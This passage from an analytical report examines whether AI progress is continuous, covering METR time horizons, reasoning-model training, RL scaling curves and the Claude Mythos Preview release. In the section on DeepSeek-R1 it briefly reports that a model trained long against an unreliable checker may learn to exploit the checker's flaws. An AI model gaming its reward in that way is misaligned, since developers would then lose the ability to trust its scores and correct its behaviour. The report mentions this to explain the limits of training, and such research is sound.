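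*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that, by contrast, was too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast more because growth seemed to have sped up.

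Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach Cotra's forecast for December. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

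By November the reported time horizon was about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is well above her January median and at her 80th percentile, but below her revised guess. The comparison is only approximate because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

Greenblatt's forecast also proved too low, at least at first. Extending the trend from GPT-5 with a 170-day doubling time gives a time horizon of just under 5 hours for February 2026, less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats a single model beating expectations as unremarkable, since some releases will be fairly large jumps. But Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did so again, which was harder to explain as ordinary variation.

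Cotra's forecast extended a trend over time, and the trend moved faster than she expected. Greenblatt instead considered how much progress a large increase in inputs had produced, and in mid-2025 he judged it to be less than he had thought possible. His observation bears more directly on the continuity premise and mildly supports it. But it is a judgment about a few months of progress at companies that rarely disclose their inputs, and he did not try to calculate a trend per unit of input.

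### When models outgrow the tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because most of METR's tasks were too easy for it. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Researchers need tasks both shorter and longer than the 50% point to estimate it, and the suite had too few longer ones. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

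METR's tasks quickly became too easy to measure the most capable models well. METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 because most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

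A saturated task suite is poorly suited to detecting jumps in capability. If two models both solve nearly every task, a large difference in ability may barely show in their scores, and a few lucky successes can produce a large difference in their plotted time horizons. METR's suite became saturated just as the trend was speeding up.

The 80% time horizon saturates later than the 50% horizon, because models reach 80% success on short tasks first. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the best public models an 80% horizon of a bit over an hour at a time when the 50% measure had mostly saturated. The 50% horizon of 12 hours is roughly ten times as long, about twice the gap that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025. The length of tasks that models complete reliably seems to have grown more slowly than the length they complete half the time. According to the essay, however, the 80% figure increasingly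 depends on niche tasks that are not central to software engineering.

Even before saturation, a few tasks could have a large influence on a model's measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original suite for having only six tasks of between 2 and 4 hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's time horizon in that range by training on such contests, and this narrow gain would look like a general one on the plot.

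Adding longer tasks may not be enough because, as Cotra points out, long projects can be divided in ways that short ones can't. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but a team can split up a month-long project, and almost always splits up one that takes years. She suspects that most huge software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. METR excludes the obvious cases, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. But if nearly all very long work can be divided like this, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to keep going on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

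### Levels are shakier than the growth rate

If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's time horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the trend than on any single value. A tenfold error in the horizons would shift the date at which models reach a given task length by about 23 months if horizons double every seven months, and by about 12 months if they double every 3.6 months.

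ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the trend by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. METR treats each task's length as exact, but it often comes from only a few human attempts, and for 29% of tasks in the 1.1 suite it is an expert's estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

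Errors in task length leave the measured growth rate unchanged only if they affect short and long tasks alike. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the longest tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and METR has understated the growth. In its January note, METR raises a related concern about the acceleration in 2025, when models were reaching the longer tasks. Most of these tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make growth look faster or slower than it was.

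A harder challenge is that the trend may not apply outside METR's task suite at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's plot with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles the companies' internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-based estimates were converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly, so the conversion may explain part of the gap.

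A fixed gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work, even a large one, would not change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found something similar in 2025, when they rated tasks for "messiness", based on features such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on less messy ones. Naam argues that the gap is now widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the 3.6-month doubling time will describe progress on benchmarks better than progress on real work.

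### Unequal steps on the scale

On METR's plot, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is the same as from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since each is a tenfold increase. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that the first step is much easier for AI. The paper re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 models, and allows a curved relation between human time and difficulty, where METR assumes a straight line. Difficulty for AI hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere.

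Where difficulty rises little with task length, a small improvement in ability produces a large rise in the time horizon. A model that can barely do 3-minute tasks is already close to doing 30-minute ones, so models passing through that range could appear to improve abruptly when their underlying ability had risen only modestly. This would be a metric artifact much like those in the dispute over emergent abilities.

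The distortion is local, though. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a straight line to difficulty against the logarithm of human time across METR's tasks, and the line explained 81% of the variation. A line can fit that well over such a wide range even if difficulty barely rises with human time in the middle. The October analysis also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours, and once rescaled, these estimates were almost identical to METR's original ones. So the overall shape of METR's trend holds, but it measures something closer to general skill at these tasks than to hours of human work.

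The trend may flatten or steepen again, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take weeks or months. If Cotra is right that very long projects break up into shorter ones, difficulty will level off, and the time horizon will rise sharply as models pass that point. A system that could do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon, even if its ability had risen steadily. METR accepts in its January note that growth will probably become faster than exponential for this reason, but nobody knows when. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about this speed-up moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

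Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* cites, went further in August 2026 and argued that no capability scale has equal steps. The mathematics partly supports him. Because the data consist only of successes and failures, a researcher can stretch the top half of an ability scale, adjust the formula that turns ability into a chance of success, and get exactly the same predictions. Whether progress looks straight, curved or abrupt can then depend on which scale the researcher chose. For example, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that two quite different formulas ranked models almost identically on a set of mathematical programming problems. The paper concludes that a time horizon summarises results on one benchmark and does not measure a mechanism.

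This weakens claims that a capability rose "twice as much" in one year as in the year before, but it affects claims about particular tasks less. If one model always fails at a task and the next always succeeds, relabelling the scale won't make the change gradual.

### Converting a lead into months

Expressing a lead in months avoids some of these problems, because a month has the same length whatever the scale. For time horizons, the conversion is

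months ahead = doubling time × log₂(measured time horizon / time horizon on trend)

Suppose the trend predicts 10 hours for a model's release date and METR measures 40. Four times the trend is two doublings, so the model is about 7 months ahead if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 14 months ahead if it doubles every 7. METR's January note says that error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling either way:

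| Doubling time of the trend | Lead at four times the trend | Range if the measurement is off by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 4 to 11 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 to 21 months |

The same model can therefore look like a modest surprise or a dramatic one, depending on which trend counts as the earlier one. If Opus 4.5 was exactly on trend at 5 hours, then Opus 4.6, at 12 hours two and a half months later, is about 2 months ahead of the faster trend and about 6 months ahead of the slower one. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from 2 months behind the faster trend to 11 months ahead of it, and that range is too wide to detect a jump of half a year.

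Sticking with the old trend creates a different problem, because a sustained change of pace and a sudden jump can produce the same lead over it. If the time horizon starts doubling every 3.6 months, then after two years the best models will be almost 23 months ahead of a seven-month trend, even if no single release stood out. The lead disappears when measured against the new trend. Telling a change of pace from a jump requires looking at the models released in between.

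### Release dates are not inputs

As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the fit doesn't use release dates, so the straight line is a real regularity. But it shows continuity relative to inputs only if the inputs also grew steadily. If a chip shortage halved the usual growth in computation for a year and a lucky discovery made up the difference, the time horizon would stay on trend even though capability had jumped relative to what developers put in. If developers instead doubled the growth of every input, the line would bend sharply upwards without any break in the relationship between inputs and capability.

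The recent acceleration raises this difficulty. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grew by a factor of about 2.2 during each doubling of the time horizon when doublings took seven months, but by only about 1.5 when they took 3.6 months. Other inputs may have grown faster to make up the difference, which would fit the premise. Or developers may be getting much more from the same inputs, which would count as a jump if the acceleration were drastic enough.

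Telling these apart would require measuring the other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning better algorithms and designs that get more out of each operation. Researchers find these multipliers using their own labour and computation for experiments. A proper test of the premise would compare time horizons with all of these inputs, including the labour that AI systems now contribute, which METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests is already large. METR's plot includes none of these inputs, and companies publish little of the data outsiders would need to add them.

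Companies also choose release dates partly for business reasons. A company that makes a sudden advance could release weaker versions first, and the public trend would look smooth. METR doesn't measure every model, and its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The public record might therefore be missing a jump, or the intermediate step that would explain one.

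## Reasoning models and inference-time compute: a change of training method

The acceleration on METR's plot roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Developers train it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever led to right answers. This is the hardest episode so far to reconcile with the continuity premise, because the new method raised scores on a wide range of tests with very little extra training compute. But scores then rose smoothly as developers put more compute into the method, and they were increasing that compute very fast.

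### How a language model learns to reason

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of the process. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from an ordinary base model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model receives questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a single numerical answer or coding problems with tests.
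2. It writes 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning before each answer.
3. The program rewards the right answers. (A smaller matter is a separate reward for laying out the answer correctly.)
4. Training makes the better answers in each group of 16 more probable and the worse ones less so.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

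Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will have at least one success in about 15% of its groups of 16, compared with fewer than 2% for a model that solves it once in a thousand. The method therefore works only if the base model already succeeds sometimes.

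The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reflecting on its reasoning. Accuracy and answer length also jumped at step 8,200 of 10,400, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, apparently because the earlier maximum had limited the model's performance.

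Longer answers improve accuracy but require more computation, because the model does another round of calculation for every token it writes. Another way to use more computation is to generate many answers and choose among them. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one answer per problem, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000.

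### The first generation's scores

The table compares GPT-4o, a conventional model, with the first reasoning models. All scores are for a single answer per problem. DeepSeek ran its own tests, so its column is only roughly comparable.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 45% | 74% | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60% | 86% | 95% | 97% |
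| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

The gains extended beyond mathematics and programming. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, but on some natural-language tasks people did not prefer o1-preview's answers. DeepSeek-R1, which had further training after the R1-Zero stage, was not much better than its conventional predecessor at software engineering. Guo and colleagues had done little RL on such tasks because checking each attempt took too long. They add that writing and similar tasks lack a reliable checker, and that a model trained for a long time with an unreliable checker may learn to exploit its flaws.

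The most dramatic gain was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that most people find easy. Language models had taken four years to go from 0% (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o), and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1's scores as modest. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, using about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, which would cost $26 at prices OpenAI later set. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, at roughly $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and argued that GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with any amount of extra computation.

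There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. A large ensemble of programs from a public contest that used little computing power could already score 81% on another set of the puzzles, so the benchmark partly measured a weakness particular to language models. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and below 3% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Even so, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, and OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles.

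### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether reasoning models had changed the overall pace of progress. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the 1.1 suite;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

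The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for each type of model | A possible step and a change of rate |
| Piecewise linear | One straight line, or two with a single breakpoint | At most one change of rate, at a date the data choose |
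| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A steadily rising rate |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | An acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more constants can usually fit past data more closely without predicting new data any better. The researchers therefore used expanding-window validation, which imitates forecasting. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting later models, added one more observation and repeated. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the following six months.

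They also prepared four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases of three companies. They tested each ranking by removing single observations or blocks of data and checking whether a different curve then ranked first. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and across these three, separate trends for reasoning and conventional models predicted performance best. Reasoning models had a one-off rise in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as conventional models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

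The one-off rise and the faster trend have different implications for continuity. Suppose conventional models gain 6 points a year on some index, and reasoning models start 3 points higher and gain 15 a year. The first reasoning model is six months ahead of the old trend. A year later, its successors are two years ahead of the old trend, with six months of that lead coming from the original step and 18 months from the steeper slope.

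The study gives stronger evidence for the acceleration than for the step. On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and most of them contain no step. The split also relies on hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before any existed, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

Epoch AI is cautious about the cause of the acceleration because the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of one another: more RL, more computation while answering, and the production of reasoning tokens. It also notes that the three accelerating measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where companies have concentrated their efforts and programs can check the answers. WeirdML tests programming too, but it allows only five submissions and no outside tools,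 conditions that recent RL training has not emphasised. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in its trend.

### The case for calling it a jump

The study's curves all plot progress against time, but the continuity premise is about progress relative to inputs. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* comes closer to testing it. It estimates how much more pre-training compute (the compute for the first and usually largest stage of training) a conventional model would have needed to match a reasoning model. It fits an S-shaped curve to conventional models' scores as a function of compute, finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divides that by the compute of the conventional model that the reasoning model was probably built on.

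On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute. Estimates for other pairs of models and other tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute. At the usual fourfold growth per year, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 20 months and a 20% increase takes less than two, so on these tests developers gained well over a year's worth of ordinary scaling with little extra training compute.

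The gain was also broad. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken were among the tasks that barely benefited. Epoch AI stresses how uncertain these numbers are, because it had little data and guessed some pairings of models, and because benchmarks tend to favour the checkable tasks at which reasoning models excel. It still sees fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks, plausibly larger than the improvement from the transformer.

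### The case for rising inputs

The alternative reading is that developers were putting far more resources into a stage of training that had previously received almost none. Total training compute barely rose because this stage was so small. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that this figure almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning (RL) stage. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains".

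On OpenAI's own charts, AIME accuracy rises smoothly, in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord reads one of these charts, which covers both o1 and o3, as showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Someone inside OpenAI would have seen every intermediate score.

Estimates of how small the RL stage was differ. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the base model. Another estimate puts R1-Zero alone at 3.75% of pre-training compute, while Epoch AI had earlier used 20% for R1. None of these figures includes failed experiments, which may have cost far more than the final run. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so some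 of the input missing from these estimates is research that nobody outside the company has measured.

The training figures also leave out computation during use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to training and half to longer thinking. If the whole gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, each half is equivalent to about a threefold increase. Using the same data, Ord attributes most of the gain to longer answers. They may disagree partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and Ord compares the models at equal length.

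The gain seems more like a jump when compared with the increase in training compute. Even a thousandfold increase in RL spending is a small increase in input if it raises the total bill by only 5%. Research effort might account for the rest of the gain, but outsiders have no separate estimate of it.

Between GPT-4o and o1, the AIME score rose by 65 points, while most reported cases of emergence stayed within 50 points. However, o1 still scored below 90% on single answers, and o1-preview scored between the two models. Changes of this importance also seem to be rare. The main difficulty for Google DeepMind's three tolerances is the breadth of the improvement, because a gain on nearly nine in ten benchmarks is hard to describe as local, even if the largest gains were in mathematics and code.

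### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Once a method exists, developers can try to forecast what more of it will bring. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on this question. They fitted the following curve to a model's pass rate on maths problems it had not trained on:

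R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. The pass rate rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, without jumps. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the pass rate is about 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid and 56% at ten times C_mid.

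A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000, and for a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. But these forecasts reach only two to three times the compute used for the fit. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, as it did between o1 and o3, that gives five to eight weeks of warning.

A curve fitted to one recipe is also of little use for predicting the results of the next. Khatri and colleagues found that different recipes had different ceilings, and that some methods that looked better at small budgets were worse at large ones. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. This modest engineering change required almost no extra compute, and no amount of extra training under the old settings would have matched its effect.

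Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to subjects outside the training data in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted curves to 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to step 350, nearly double the compute. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for average scores but less reliable for coding and planning. Within the fitted range, a curve with a ceiling and a straight line against log compute were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond that range, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, but a straight line over a limited range isn't enough to locate the ceiling.

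Ord argued in November 2025 that RL could provide few further gains at low cost. By his reading of OpenAI's charts, RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to improve performance as much as a 100-fold increase in the compute used to answer. He estimated that the industry had already scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which is infeasible. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability from RL.

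Epoch AI had similarly expected the growth of RL compute to slow to the overall rate for training compute, fourfold a year, once RL used as much compute as the rest of training. METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown in progress on software tasks. That doesn't refute either forecast about RL, because better methods, longer answers and AI-assisted research could all have kept progress going as RL growth slowed.

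### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives models new abilities or makes them better at using ones they already have. This affects how much warning a developer can get, because if the base model already has the abilities, the developer can find them by giving it enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concluded that current RL training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve.

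Training can raise accuracy and shrink this range at the same time. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%, for an average of 26%. After RL, it might solve the first in 95% of attempts and never solve the second, which raises the average to 47.5%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would very probably solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

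One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. On that measure, RL improved results at every number of attempts.

Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of RL depends on the task, the training data and the base model. On a planning task called BoxNet, maths training raised their Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, the same training raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the score with 1,024 attempts. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy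 missing from the base model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the base model lacked a strategy, because one it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples. In their mathematical model, shifting weight among existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RL improves simple steps until the model can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. This may be compatible with the view that RL draws out existing abilities. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for testers to see. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but the ability to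 solve the whole problem is new for practical purposes. Testers could anticipate this gain by testing the steps separately, but not by running many attempts at the whole problem.

### Google DeepMind's caveats

Google DeepMind published its plan in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview was released, but the plan's evidence that performance on broad benchmarks improves smoothly comes from studies of earlier, conventional models. However, the plan includes two caveats that fit reasoning models well.

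The first caveat is about elicitation. Outsiders may find a way to improve models already in use, as chain-of-thought prompting illustrated. Google DeepMind also notes that training after the main run can add considerable capability with little compute.

Reasoning training raises this risk mainly for models with public weights. RL requires access to the weights, so users of a hosted model can't normally apply it, but anyone can apply it to a model they have downloaded. Many organisations could afford the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent. A base model that passed its safety tests in early 2024 could have become far better at mathematics and programming by early 2025 without any action by its developer. Guo and colleagues also showed that smaller models can improve at reasoning by training on a reasoning model's output.

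The other caveat is that a radically different training technique could bring a sudden improvement, though Google DeepMind considers this unlikely. It expects such a technique to follow its own scaling law, much as transformers scale differently from the networks they replaced. Reasoning training is the best candidate so far. As predicted, it followed its own smooth curve, but that curve started higher and rose faster than the old one, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

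### Ability that depends on the user's budget

Developers could test a finished conventional model and treat its score as a fixed property. This is harder with reasoning models, because the same weights perform differently depending on how long the model reasons and how many attempts it gets. Ord found that using 100 times more computation to answer commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to 80%. A gain that large would be startling between two generations of models, but users can buy it for a model already on sale.

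Repeated attempts are the simplest way to spend the money. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, as METR's results show, so actual gains are smaller than they would be if attempts were independent. The user must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy for a program with tests, and often for an attempt to break into a computer, but hard for a research plan. A version of o1 that OpenAI specialised for programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem,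 it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

A safety test therefore measures what a model can do with a particular amount of computation. The developer of a hosted model can limit how long it thinks, as OpenAI did when it released o3 with less computation than the preview had. But the developer can't easily stop a determined user from making many separate attempts, and it has no control over a model that people run on their own machines. As computation gets cheaper, users can also get more ability from an old model for the same money, without further spending on development.

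Because these gains are steady, a developer can test a model at several compute budgets and extrapolate to larger ones, provided the model gives usable results. When ARC Prize set the released o3 to high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and those tended to be the easier ones. Long tasks such as simulated hacking exercises are also expensive to test, since a single attempt can cost thousands of dollars.

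## One large release: Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Reasoning training improved several companies' models within months, but a large gain can also come from a single release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and offered it only to selected partners that maintain important software. On Anthropic's own capability index, it was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. Measured against the best models from all developers, its lead was only a month or two. Anthropic's next record-setting model stayed above that earlier company trend, so the result was probably not a fluke. By November, the company's models seemed to be improving faster than before.

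### How Anthropic measured the jump

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the announcement, uses a modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI applies the same statistical method to different data, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few tests link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

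To look for a change of pace, Anthropic took each model's best score, dropped every model that had not set a new company record, and fitted a line in two pieces. The line changes slope at a chosen model, the breakpoint, and Anthropic divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The lowest and highest come from these two:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
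|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

A single upward step could produce both results. Suppose Mythos Preview gained 6 points over the old trend all at once. A line that starts at Opus 4.6 gains those points over two months, which adds 36 points a year to its slope. A line that starts at Opus 4.5 gains them over about four and a half months, which adds only 16. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the choice of breakpoint, and a high ratio doesn't show that progress had sped up permanently.

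Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them could help estimate the model's score precisely. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. The size of the bend in the trend also varied significantly with the data and method used, and Anthropic did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

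### Five months ahead, or eight months in two

Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it trailed Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. The lead in time is

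5.8 points ÷ 13.6 points a year = 0.43 years, or about 5 months.

The same calculation puts Opus 4.7 about one month ahead. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% range of 156.2 to 162.8. If the April estimate has a range of the same width, the model's lead is roughly 3 to 9 months, not counting uncertainty about the line itself.

Multiplying the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the ratio of 4.3 gives another estimate, 8.6 months of progress in two. This is higher than the five-month figure partly because it counts all the progress since Opus 4.6, including the two months of progress expected from the old trend. By the same count, a model five months ahead of trend has made about seven months of progress in two.

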